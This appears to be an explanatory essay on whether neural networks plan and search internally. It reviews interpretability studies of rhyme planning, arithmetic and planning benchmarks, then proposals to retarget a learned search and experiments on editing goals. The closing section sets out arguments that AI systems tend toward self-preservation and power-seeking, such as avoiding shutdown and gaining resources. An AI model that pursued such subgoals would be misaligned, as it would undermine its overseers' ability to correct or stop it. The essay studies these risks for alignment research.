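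The researchers broke the model's activations into simpler features and found ones for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break. They had expected the model to improvise, picking a word that suited both the sound and the sense only when it reached the end of the line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote about "a powerful habit" instead. They also injected a feature for "green" from another poem, which changed the ending only when they did it at the line break. In a sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. In one poem, "Illuminating the peaceful night" became "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

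The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features strengthened features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". The model had therefore worked backwards from an ending to a phrase that could introduce it. It also had two possible endings active at once, and if it was choosing between them, this was a very small search in the narrow sense. However, the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some, or the model may not always plan.

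### How far ahead smaller models plan

Being able to read a future word from a model's activations doesn't prove that the model planned it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, whose output a probe could probably predict many steps ahead though the task needs no planning. The paper therefore sets two conditions for planning. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write that word, which the paper calls forward planning. The same representation must also cause it to write earlier words that make the later one fit, which the paper calls backward planning. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", but this isn't backward planning, because the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was.

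Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on sentences where the next word depends on the one after it. For example, "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an" because the word after that is "accountant". The smallest models always produced "a", while the largest produced "an" in more than 80 per cent of the sentences that needed it. In a similar task, the smaller models could write "there are 1 dog" even when they had computed that one dog was left, so their errors didn't come only from failing to predict the later word.

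Features for the planned word were active before the model chose between "a" and "an". Suppressing these features made "an" less likely where it was correct. Boosting them to five times their usual strength corrected many of the models' mistakes, including some by the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which seem to have a weak form of the same mechanism.

Couplets require planning over a longer distance, and the Qwen models did little planning when writing them. The largest model rhymed about 60 per cent of the time, but it usually began the second line with hardly any plan. Near the end of that line, it retrieved the rhyming sound from the first line and produced a word to match. When the researchers swapped the rhyming sound at the end of the first line, the last word of the larger models' second line often changed to match, but the words leading up to it made the new rhyme no more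 likely than the original words did. The models did sometimes plan short phrases. For example, a feature for "night" could become active a few words early and lead to "in the night".

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, use a simpler method and draw a stronger conclusion, that implicit planning is a universal mechanism. They took the average activations for lines ending in one sound, subtracted the average for another sound, and added 1.5 times the difference at a single token. They tested this on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and it generally changed both the rhyme and the words before it. Without steering, Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards words that rhyme with "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The researchers also gave models their own second lines without the first line or the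 last word, and every model supplied a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance.

The two studies disagree partly about what counts as planning. A model could pass the missing-word test by choosing an ending only a few words in advance, as the larger Qwen models sometimes did. Steering also worked well at the last word of the first line, where a model would look for the rhyming sound anyway. Changing the sound stored there would affect the rhyme even if the model had not planned the next line.

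Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied where language models store information about a coming rhyme. They tested Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. In all three families, probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break, and were more accurate in larger models. Ma and Rui then copied in activations from a poem with a different rhyme to test whether the models used the information the probes had found.

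Only Gemma-3-27B used information at the line break to choose its rhyme. In its early layers, the rhyme depended on the activations at the rhyming word. Around layer 30, the influence moved to the line break, and copying the activations there changed the rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time. Five attention heads carried most of this information. In every other model, copying activations at the line break had almost no effect, and the model relied on the rhyming word throughout. As with the Sokoban network, a successful probe didn't mean the network used the information.

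The 63 per cent figure comes from only five pairs of prompts and has a confidence interval of 48 to 78 per cent, but the contrast with the other models is large. Size alone can't explain the contrast, because the largest Llama model has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma-3-27B. A transformer can attend to the first line at any later point, so it can write good couplets without storing a plan at the line break.

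None of these studies found a single planner that a model applies to every kind of text. Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms for choosing "an" and for completing couplets, and they describe the Qwen models' planning abilities as piecemeal. They think pretraining may be one cause, because the model always continues from the correct text and so never has to deal with having written "a" before "accountant". Reinforcement learning makes a model continue from its own words, which may encourage more planning.

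### How many steps fit into one pass

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured how many steps of planning a model can fit into one pass. In its puzzle, several paths of equal length lead away from a central point. The model receives the endpoint of one path and a list of all the links, and must name the first point after the centre on that path. The paths all look alike near the centre, so the model has to trace the links between the endpoint and the centre.

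| Model | Longest path on which it beat guessing |
|---|---|
| Small transformer trained only on this puzzle | 3 steps |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, with extra training on the puzzle | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4, given a few examples, with written reasoning switched off | 7 steps |

Models trained on five-step paths could also solve some paths of six, seven or eight steps, but models trained directly on those longer paths never did better than guessing. The networks could therefore carry out more steps than training could teach them from scratch. Each model trained on paths of a single length and got credit only for the right answer, so a method that traced half the path got no credit. Hubinger and colleagues had foreseen this problem for gradient descent. Saparov and colleagues' balanced training set avoided it because the easy cases let their networks extend a short search into a longer one.

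When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the path backwards from the endpoint, the models learned to handle 20 steps after only 20 training updates. Deep search is much easier for a language model to learn when it can write out the intermediate steps.

### Arithmetic by many small rules

Arithmetic was an early example of a language model succeeding without anything like search or the methods taught in school. When Nikankin and colleagues looked at earlier stages of a model's training, they found that the small rules they had identified were already the main source of correct answers, so the rules had not replaced an earlier, more orderly method.

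*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) presents evidence that three models represent numbers as points on a helix and add by rotation, much as a clock hand at 3 points to 8 after moving forward five hours. Middle layers build the helix for the sum, and later layers use it to produce the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses the memorised fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95.

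Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found largely separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits. In one test, a model was given 347 + 231, which it would have answered with 578. When the researchers replaced the activations of the units group with those from a sum whose answer was 773, the model answered 573. In Llama-3-8B, such swaps changed only the intended digit in 51 per cent of additions for the units, 33 per cent for the tens and 68.5 per cent for the hundreds. The researchers argue that models do arithmetic through structured parts, not merely through a collection of rules.

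The same parts of a model can also work in different settings. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama-3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code, and found a core set of neurons shared by all three formats. When a model got a calculation right in one format and wrong in another, the researchers copied the shared neurons' activations from the correct run into the failed one. This repaired more than 97 per cent of the addition and subtraction errors. Some of that success is unsurprising because the correct run had already reached the answer, but the result does show that the later layers can use the answer in the same form whether the question was an equation or a word problem.

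"Bag of heuristics" now looks like too loose a description, because the rules form groups with distinct jobs and the model reuses them. The model still isn't searching on either definition, because it doesn't compare possible answers and each group of neurons handles one kind of operation. The newer results still fit Vendrov's argument, but they are weak evidence about tasks that rules like these can't handle.

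### Does written reasoning search?

Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before they answer, and these often read like a search, with false starts and changes of approach. The text isn't a reliable record of how the model reached its answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the 1, but its internal features showed the two parallel paths. When a model can't solve a problem in one pass, though, the written steps are part of the computation, and researchers can check whether those steps cover the possibilities.

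Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, argue that the reasoning models of the time explored haphazardly. They call an exploration systematic if every step follows the rules of the problem, it reaches a solution, and every state it visits either leads towards a solution or helps to rule out alternatives. They then estimate what happens to a model that sometimes overlooks a branch. Suppose a problem requires d two-way choices and has m solutions, and at each choice the model keeps the branch it needs with probability q. Its chance of finding a solution is

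1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m.

With q at 0.9, this gives:

| Choices | One solution | Eight solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 14% | 69% |
| 50 | 0.6% | 4% |

A model like this would look almost perfect on short problems with many solutions, but its success rate would fall sharply on long ones. The formula treats each solution as a separate chance of success. Solutions in a real tree often share branches, but the decline with depth doesn't depend on their being separate.

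Lu and colleagues found many kinds of error in how models search. Asked to make 24 from 12, 13, 2 and 8, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 several times, getting 19 each time, before it found 8 × (13 − 12 + 2). QwQ-32B went back and forth between two failed ideas about 90 times until it ran out of tokens. Other models skipped cases, returned to the wrong point after a dead end, or used numbers that weren't in the problem.

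These failures come from not keeping track of what has been tried, which an ordinary search program does with a list. They are better evidence of inefficient search than of no search, since a model that tries one combination, rejects it and tries another is comparing candidates. People also repeat themselves and miss cases when they work without notes. The models in the study date from early 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how systematic current models are.

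*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested whether language models plan their steps before writing them. Probes on a model's activations usually had the right token among their five guesses when it was one or two steps ahead, but their accuracy fell quickly after that. They predicted further ahead only in tasks with a regular pattern, such as deciding whether a count is odd or even. The models in these tests seem to have worked out most of their steps while writing them.

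Outside code can manage the search, as it does in AlphaZero. The code keeps several partial solutions, prompts the language model to extend or score them, and returns to an earlier one when an attempt fails. Wei and colleagues report that such methods commonly improve results in mathematics and programming by 10 to 40 per cent over having the model write a single solution. Gains that large suggest that the models weren't making full use of alternatives on their own.

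Transformers can manage such a search. Kim, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this ability separately in *Transformers in the Dark*. Their model chooses which point in a hidden tree to open next, and the environment returns the next branches and a rough score. The researchers proved that an idealised transformer can carry out several standard search strategies in this setting. They also trained small transformers to imitate the strategies, and some of these handled deeper trees than they had trained on.

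An existing language model, Qwen3-8B, did about as well as opening points at random, and worse with its written reasoning switched on. Extra training on examples of search improved it considerably. Transformers can therefore learn to search from demonstrations, but ordinary training hadn't taught this small model to search in an unfamiliar setting.

### Changing an answer without writing

Some experimental models reason by running the same layers repeatedly instead of writing text. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) studied one with 3.5 billion parameters. Researchers can stop it after any repetition and read off the answer it would give. Cui and Ye tested it on 260 four-option multiple-choice questions and tracked its preferences among the options over 30 repetitions.

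The model first spread its probability over all four options, then favoured one, and sometimes switched to another. When asked what starfish are, it favoured "fish" before switching to "echinoderm". It switched in 32 per cent of runs, and those runs were more accurate than the others. In 72 per cent of the switches, it moved away from the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. Replacing the wrong options with obviously unrelated ones made it settle on an answer sooner.

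Cui and Ye call this search with backtracking. The model compares candidate answers, but the question supplies all four, so the model doesn't have to generate any. The shift from "fish" to "echinoderm" could also come from slower recall overriding a quick association. In 48 per cent of the changes, the new answer was also wrong. The experiment shows that repeated computation can revise an initial answer, but not that the model can build a plan. Cui and Ye also point out that they studied only one small model.

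### 360 new planning problems

The plans a language model returns can show how well it handles new problems, however it produces them. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025, updated 2026) tested language models on the kind of problem that classical planners solve. They took eight domains from the 2023 planning competition, including Blocksworld, Sokoban and Spanner, and generated 45 new problems for each. An older benchmark for language models has Blocksworld problems with at most five blocks and shortest plans of at most 16 steps. The new set has problems with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps.

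Each model received the formal description of the domain and the problem, two solved examples from other domains, and a list of common mistakes. It had to write the whole plan without running code. A separate program then checked every step, and a valid plan of any length counted as a solution. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory for each problem.

The researchers also made a second version of every problem, replacing the names of all actions, facts and objects with random strings. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 360.

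| Solver | Original names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more problems than Scorpion Maidu, the best of the classical planners, but the results varied by domain. In Spanner, where relaxation misleads classical heuristics, Gemini solved all 45 problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 30. Gemini also solved more problems in Childsnack, which involves making and serving sandwiches (44 to 23). Scorpion Maidu solved more in Sokoban (22 to 15) and in Rovers, where vehicles collect samples and images (31 to 16).

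According to Corrêa and colleagues, the models do especially well where the same pattern of actions repeats. Gemini's written reasoning combines general techniques with methods suited to one domain. In Blocksworld it often unstacks all the blocks and rebuilds from the bottom up, which requires very little comparison of plans.

GPT-5 wrote one valid plan with 1,729 steps, for a lift carrying passengers between floors. Getting that many steps right is an achievement, because a model that got each step right 99.9 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would complete a plan that long less than one time in five. But such a plan may need little search, because the lift can deliver one passenger after another by the same routine.

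On the broad definition, it hardly matters whether the model compared many plans. It took a formal goal and a set of rules, found a method that worked, and returned a plan. It did this in eight quite different domains, without examples from the domain it was working on. The Sokoban and Blocksworld networks can each handle only a much narrower range. It matters more whether the models were remembering the methods or working them out, and the random names help to test this.

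### What renaming can and can't show

The names in a planning problem carry information that a language model can use without working through the rules. Someone who reads about trucks, packages and cities already knows to load a package before driving. If an action's name is a random string, the reader can learn what the action does only from its preconditions and effects. Renaming doesn't change which plans are valid or how long the shortest one is. It doesn't affect a classical planner, for the same reason that it didn't affect h_add.

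GPT-4.1 solved 20 problems with the original names and none with random ones, so it must have depended heavily on familiar words. With random names, DeepSeek-R1 solved 41 per cent fewer problems, GPT-5 26 per cent fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro 6 per cent fewer. The newer models were much better at working from the rules alone. Small differences in the scores mean little, however. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport problems with random names than with the original ones, and there is no reason the original names should have made those problems harder.

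A model can also recognise a disguised domain from its structure. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it regularly did so for Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport. For example, it might recognise Sokoban from a grid where one object pushes another, and could then use what it had learned about Sokoban in training. It never identified the other four domains. If recognition explained its success, its score should have fallen much further on those.

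| Domains | Original names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Four that it recognised | 104 | 97 |
| Four that it didn't recognise | 141 | 134 |

The score fell by seven problems in each group. This is good evidence that Gemini 3.1 Pro can plan from unfamiliar descriptions, at least in domains like these. It could still have learned general habits from the many similar problems that planning researchers have published. Using such habits on a new problem would count as general-purpose search on the broad definition, as long as they work for a wide enough range of goals.

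A large drop would be harder to interpret than a small one. Random strings are tedious to read and easy to mix up, so people would probably make more mistakes with them too, even if they planned in the same way. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning for the renamed problems and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, so some of its additional failures may be due to running out of tokens.

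Debnath and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5-72B on 40 small Blocksworld problems, replacing a growing share of the names for facts and actions with meaningless ones.

| Names replaced | Valid plans |
|---|---|
| None | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| All | 40.0% |

The model never refused to answer, but it wrote more actions that were malformed or against the rules. With only 40 problems, the individual steps are uncertain, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the first and last rows, 52.0 to 79.9 and 26.3 to 55.4, overlap slightly. Qwen lost 11 of its 27 successes, about the same proportion as DeepSeek-R1, although Qwen's problems were far easier. Qwen was also limited to 2,048 tokens for its whole answer, which left much less room to work through the rules.

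The two studies are therefore compatible. Qwen's fall from 67.5 to 40.0 per cent is a result for an older model with little space to reason, so we should not treat it as typical of language models in general. Among the models that Corrêa and colleagues tested, the effect of renaming had become small by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Language models need much more computing hardware to plan than classical planners do. The classical planners ran on a single processor core and solved some problems in seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory to run. Classical planners also still have a clear advantage when the plan has to be the shortest possible. However, a language model can start from an ordinary description of a problem, whereas a classical planner needs someone to write out the facts and actions first.

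### Open problems in mathematics and computer science

A model may solve a new planning problem because it resembles one in the training data. This explanation is less likely for the open problems that AI systems solved in autumn 2026, including the Exponential Time Hypothesis and the VP versus VNP problem, because there was no known solution to remember. These results show that AI can solve problems that nobody had solved before, including experts who had spent years on them.

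A language model's finished proof doesn't by itself show how it was found, because at least three processes could have produced the same proof. The model might have explored many approaches in its written reasoning, splitting the problem into parts and abandoning the approaches that failed. Outside code might have run many separate attempts and kept the one that passed a check, as Levin's search does with programs. Much of the search would then have happened outside the model. Or the model might have learned from the mathematical literature which techniques suit which problems, so that one of its first few ideas worked. This last case would fit Shah's argument that most of a system's ability could lie in the process that suggests plans.

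The number of attempts and the records of failed ones would help to distinguish these explanations. A model that succeeded after a handful of tries must have made very good suggestions, while one that needed a million relied much more on the check. Records of failures are also needed to calculate a success rate, because a list of solved problems doesn't show how many others the same systems tried and failed to solve.

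Mathematics also has an unusually reliable way to recognise success. A proof checker such as Lean can reject a bad proof however convincing it looks, so a system can make thousands of mistakes and still return a correct result. Someone planning a house move has no such checker, so a mistake such as overlooking that the sofa is too wide for the door can go unnoticed until moving day.

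## The proposal to give a trained search a new goal

Hubinger and colleagues worried that a search inside a trained network would pursue whatever goal training happened to give it. Wentworth saw an opportunity in such a search, because if it takes its goal as an input, engineers who can find that input could overwrite it. His 2022 post *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* calls this strategy "Just Retarget the Search". The strategy relies on interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, which includes the probing and patching that researchers used on Leela and the Sokoban network.

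The strategy has three steps:

1. Find the search process inside the trained system.
2. Find the system's own concept of what people want it to pursue, such as what its user intends.
3. Set the search's goal input to that concept.

Suppose a household robot has learned to plan for high ratings from its owner. To predict the ratings, it may also have learned a concept of what the owner intends. The engineers would keep its planning methods and its knowledge of the house, but change the test its plans must pass from "a high rating" to "what the owner intends".

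Wentworth assumes that Hubinger and colleagues are right and the system develops a retargetable search. He also assumes that the system has a usable concept of the target, which depends on some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different minds learning about the same world end up with many of the same concepts. He accepts that either assumption could fail, but suggests that a system without a retargetable search might not be very dangerous anyway. That would be true only if dangerous abilities require such a search. A system that planned well using many learned rules could still do harm, and it would have no single goal input to edit.

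If both assumptions hold, the strategy would solve inner alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the goal its developers chose. It wouldn't help with outer alignment, the problem of choosing the right goal, so Wentworth wouldn't want to try it on a superintelligent system, where a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous. He would prefer a target that would do less harm if it were slightly wrong, such as a disposition to accept correction. He presents the strategy as a baseline that makes the remaining problems easy to see.

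### Which goal to overwrite

In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Shah doubted that the search was the right part to change. He described a system in which one part forms subgoals and turns each into a problem statement, and a search routine solves whatever problem it receives. Giving the routine a new goal would achieve little if the first part soon replaced it. Most of the alignment work would then involve the part that writes the problem statements.

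Wentworth replied that he had roughly this kind of system in mind, but that the search would do much of the subgoal formation itself by calling itself on subproblems. He said engineers should therefore change only the "outermost call", whose goal isn't a step towards another goal. For the driver going from Los Angeles to Seattle, they would replace Seattle with Denver and let the search find its own intermediate stops. If they replaced every goal with Denver, the search could no longer look for a route to the first stop. Shah accepted that a trained system could plausibly work this way and saw no strong reason why the strategy would fail on such a system, though he wasn't sure where the system's concepts would be.

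They also disagreed about how hard it would be to retarget a person's search. Shah expected it to be hard in an adult, even for someone who could read and edit the brain perfectly. Wentworth thought it would basically work, since people already take on almost arbitrary tasks in their jobs. He added that most people spend most of their time acting on stored answers, and that a person with a fixed search target would pursue it single-mindedly, unlike a normal human. His point about stored answers lends some support to Shah's view, because a new goal for the search might leave much of the behaviour unchanged in a system that acts mostly on learned rules.

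Shah's other main reason for preferring different safety schemes was that they can use weaker interpretability tools. Retargeting requires engineers to find both the search and the concept. In debate, one of the other schemes, two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. One could point out that its opponent's neurons for synthesising pathogens are active, which would be useful even if nobody understood the rest of the network. Shah allowed that, on some assumptions, such partial evidence might not reduce the most serious risks at all.

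Another commenter suggested a weaker version of retargeting, in which engineers who could read the search's goal but not change it would restart training with different settings until they found a goal they liked. But repeated attempts would also favour networks whose goals are misread by the tool the engineers use to read them.

The commenter who argued that Stockfish's heuristics would be useless for a new aim also worried about competition. A retargeted system might pursue human values much less efficiently than rival systems pursue the goals they were trained on, and so lose to them. The reply was that competition might be mild, and that people with such good tools could retarget all the systems that mattered.

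### Pointing at a concept

Wentworth expects the second step to be more like writing the target in the system's internal language than picking a concept from a list. He guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express than "human values".

A system has no reason to learn a concept more precisely than its training requires. If the robot's owner has only ever made simple requests, its concept of intention may cover "bring me some tea" but leave open what the owner intends when ordering a fourth bottle of wine at midnight. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, wrote in the same comments that concepts also run into unclear cases because the system keeps learning, and because it may consider plans that lead to situations unlike any it has met. A better search makes the second problem worse, since it finds more unusual plans.

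The target concept may also stop corresponding to anything clear if the system thoroughly reorganises its picture of the world as it learns. Wentworth wants the system to be competent enough to handle such shifts. He also suggests retargeting it repeatedly during training, so that it doesn't become misaligned before anyone intervenes. But as Byrnes points out, early in training the system hasn't yet learned the concepts people want it to pursue, so the first edits would have to use cruder ones.

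*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a more basic difficulty, which is that an agent's goal need not be fully encoded inside it. In its example, a mouse learns to find cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. Its goal is cheese partly because cheese is the yellow thing in its surroundings. If an engineer copied the mouse's target into an animal that lived among lemons, that animal might look for lemons instead.

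### A network that looks for cheese

The closest early experiment is in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), a project that Turner supervised. It examined the goals of a network that another team had trained to reach a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. When it was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner diverged, the network reached the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time. The researchers could predict its choice with 82.4 per cent accuracy from three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the point where the paths split. The network therefore seems to have at least two goals, and the layout of the maze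 affects which one it pursues.

About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a grid of 16 by 16 numbers. The researchers found 11 whose high values marked the position of the cheese. They tested these channels by replacing their contents with values from a different maze. The network's preferred move at the point where the paths split changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. So the channels mostly carry the cheese's position, but they affect the network in other ways too.

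The researchers then edited the channels by hand. When they set one number in one channel to +5.5 and left the other 32,767 numbers at that stage unchanged, the network often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese, targeted every open square in turn, and calculated the average per-step probability that the network would take the direct route. On 13-by-13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11.

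The figures of 65 and 70 per cent are for single steps, not for how often the network reached its target. With a constant probability of 0.647 per step, it would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move only about once in 80 attempts, though it could still arrive after some detours. The network tended to go to the top-right corner anyway, and the edits worked least well for squares far from the path there. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese.

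The experiment shows that a trained network can have a goal input that people can find and change, but it is less clear that the edits changed the network's goal. In another test, the researchers recorded the difference in activations with and without cheese in the maze. When they subtracted that difference while the network was running, it usually behaved as though the cheese were hidden. Setting a number in a cheese channel may likewise make the network represent cheese where there is none. That would change the world model but not the goal specification. A robot that engineers redirected in this way would have a false belief about where the cheese was, and might resume its old goal when it found the square empty.

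The other goal was also hard to remove. The researchers found that adding a certain pattern of activations drew the network towards the top-right corner, but subtracting the pattern didn't make the network any less likely to go there.

### Later attempts to edit goals

A 2025 project, *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, set out to test Wentworth's idea directly. It trained a five-million-parameter transformer to play Craftax, a simplified 2D game in the style of Minecraft, chosen because it rewards many different tasks that share skills such as fighting and navigation. Probes on the agent's activations could predict which item it would gather or make next, but they did no better than probes on the raw game state, and adding the probes' patterns to the activations didn't change the agent's goal.

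Editing the weights worked better. The researchers gave copies of the agent further training on a single task, such as killing cows or making torches, and then moved only the most-changed weights back into the original. Moving between 500 and 50,000 of the five million weights was enough for the original to match the retrained copy. When the agent received the weights for two tasks, it usually pursued both. The researchers concluded that the agent has partly retargetable reflexes but no retargetable long-term reasoning. Each new goal also required a separate round of training, whereas Wentworth's strategy requires an input that accepts goals the system wasn't trained on.

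Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a cleaner separation between goal and world model in a transformer trained to continue random taxi routes through Manhattan. Its input gives the start, the destination and the turns so far. One set of features represents the current junction and favours legal turns, while what they call a "goal compass" represents the direction of the destination. When they set the compass to a chosen direction, the taxi followed it for 12 moves, with a median error of 18.1 degrees. When they removed the compass, the taxi still made legal turns but was much worse at reaching distant destinations. This edit is closer to what Wentworth proposes than the cheese edit is, because it doesn't change the network's record of where the taxi is, although it can only specify a direction of travel.

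A single edit may not be enough to change a language model's goal, because the goal may not stay in one place for long. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a 32-billion-parameter coding model prompts that listed two to four small programming tasks. They found a set of attention heads that carry information about the next task. While the model was working through one list, they made 250 of these heads read a list with a different next task, and the model wrote code for that task about 94 per cent of the time. This happened even when the two prompts asked for different programming languages, so the heads were carrying information about what to do rather than the exact text to write.

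The researchers had to keep the substitution in place for every token the model wrote afterwards. They argue that the model keeps returning to the task list, comparing it with the code so far and working on what remains, rather than storing its current goal and carrying it forward. To test this, they copied in the heads' record of progress from another run. The model then skipped to the task their account predicted in about 57 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent for random heads. If they are right, engineers who wanted to retarget the model would have to control what it reads about its goal throughout the task.

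The 94 per cent figure is impressive, but the goals were short operations spelled out in a prompt, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome. Editing the prompt could have made the same change. The experiment doesn't show how to change a goal that the model acquired in training and that isn't stated in a prompt.

Other attempts to use a readable representation for control have failed. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that a probe could predict fairly well how settled a model was on its next action, but no edit tried at the same place reliably made it choose a particular action. *ManipScope* (2026) replaced a robot controller's internal forecast of the future with one from a run with a different goal. The robot's planned movements changed, but there was no good evidence that the changes favoured the new goal. In the only two comparisons where the forecasts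 clearly pointed to different objects, the planned movement shifted about 4 millimetres away from the intended object.

Retraining is the usual way to change a network's goal, but it can leave the old goal partly in place. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 96 agents to reach one kind of object in a maze and then retrained them, in most cases on a different kind. In new mazes with two objects, the agents still valued the colours and shapes of their first goal, even when the second stage had never rewarded those features. This is a good reason to want a method that sets the goal directly, but such a method might not work, because a network with several overlapping preferences may not have one goal input that controls them all.

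### What success would look like

*Looking for goal representations in an RL agent*, an update on a 2024 project, proposes training an agent to collect red keys and blue keys, then editing it, without retraining, so that it collects purple ones. If that proved too hard, researchers could try moving the "goal" part of a blue-key agent into a red-key agent. The purple-key version is the better test because the agent can't have a ready-made routine for a goal it has never pursued, though the new goal differs from the old ones only in the colour of the key.

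A system that handles many kinds of goal needs a harder test. Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to plan the cheapest trip, and researchers edit its goal input so that it aims for the shortest journey instead. It should now plan as well as an unedited copy asked for the shortest journey, including steps nobody mentioned, such as booking a taxi to catch an earlier train. It should also still answer correctly when asked which trip is cheapest. If it now represents the fast train as the cheap one, the researchers have changed its world model, as the cheese edits may have done.

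The edit should then work for very different goals, such as finding a bug or settling a dispute, without a new search for the right neurons each time. It should also hold throughout a long task, even when the assistant meets things its earlier training taught it to pursue. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, show that such attractions can persist even when the goal is clear. They asked a language model to reach a marked square in a maze that also contained a useless key. The model nearly always reached the square, but it picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves were towards the key. If the edited assistant keeps making detours for discounts, it still has some of its old goal.

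## What arguments about powerful AI take from the idea

Wentworth's proposal depends on engineers finding a search and giving it a good goal. Most arguments about danger from powerful AI start with a capable search whose goal or evaluation is slightly wrong. Four of these arguments use the idea of search in quite different ways, so evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

### Convergent subgoals

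Suppose a machine's goal is to keep a river clean for ten years. More money would buy better equipment, and the machine can't finish the job if someone switches it off in the second year. Money and continued operation would also help a machine run a library or cure a disease. Steve Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) concluded that intelligent machines with very different final goals would tend to share convergent subgoals, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown.

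The argument assumes that these subgoals raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals, and that the machine chooses its actions for their expected results. A general-purpose search would satisfy the second premise. It could work out from its goal and its world model that money helps, without ever being rewarded for seeking it, whereas a system of learned rules would have to learn to seek money in training. But the search needs a world model that covers bank accounts and off switches, and a goal that extends far enough into the future for them to matter. Leela's network has neither, so its look-ahead can't lead it to resist being shut down.

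*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of the first premise. The theorem is about an agent in a world with finitely many states. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

For example, a robot can either switch itself off for good or enter a workshop and settle in any one of three places. These four final states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, and the robot's goal is to get the highest average reward in the long run. Of the 24 ways to assign the rewards, switching off is best in the six where the off state has the 4, and staying on is best in the other 18.

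The theorem extends this count to larger worlds. It applies when the long-run outcomes available after one choice include a copy of those available after another, and neither set overlaps with the agent's remaining outcomes. Then, for any reward function, at least as many reshufflings of the rewards favour the choice with more outcomes as favour the other.

The paper defines the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to get reward from there, across a range of reward functions:

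Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

Here V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, when each step's reward counts γ times as much as the one before. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction in front puts the result on the scale of a single step's reward. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2. A state from which the robot can reach and stay in either of two states has a power of 2/3, and with three to choose from, the power is 3/4.

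In Pac-Man, dying immediately leads to a single "game over" state, while surviving leaves thousands of long-run outcomes open. Most reward functions therefore favour survival, although few of them resemble the game's real score.

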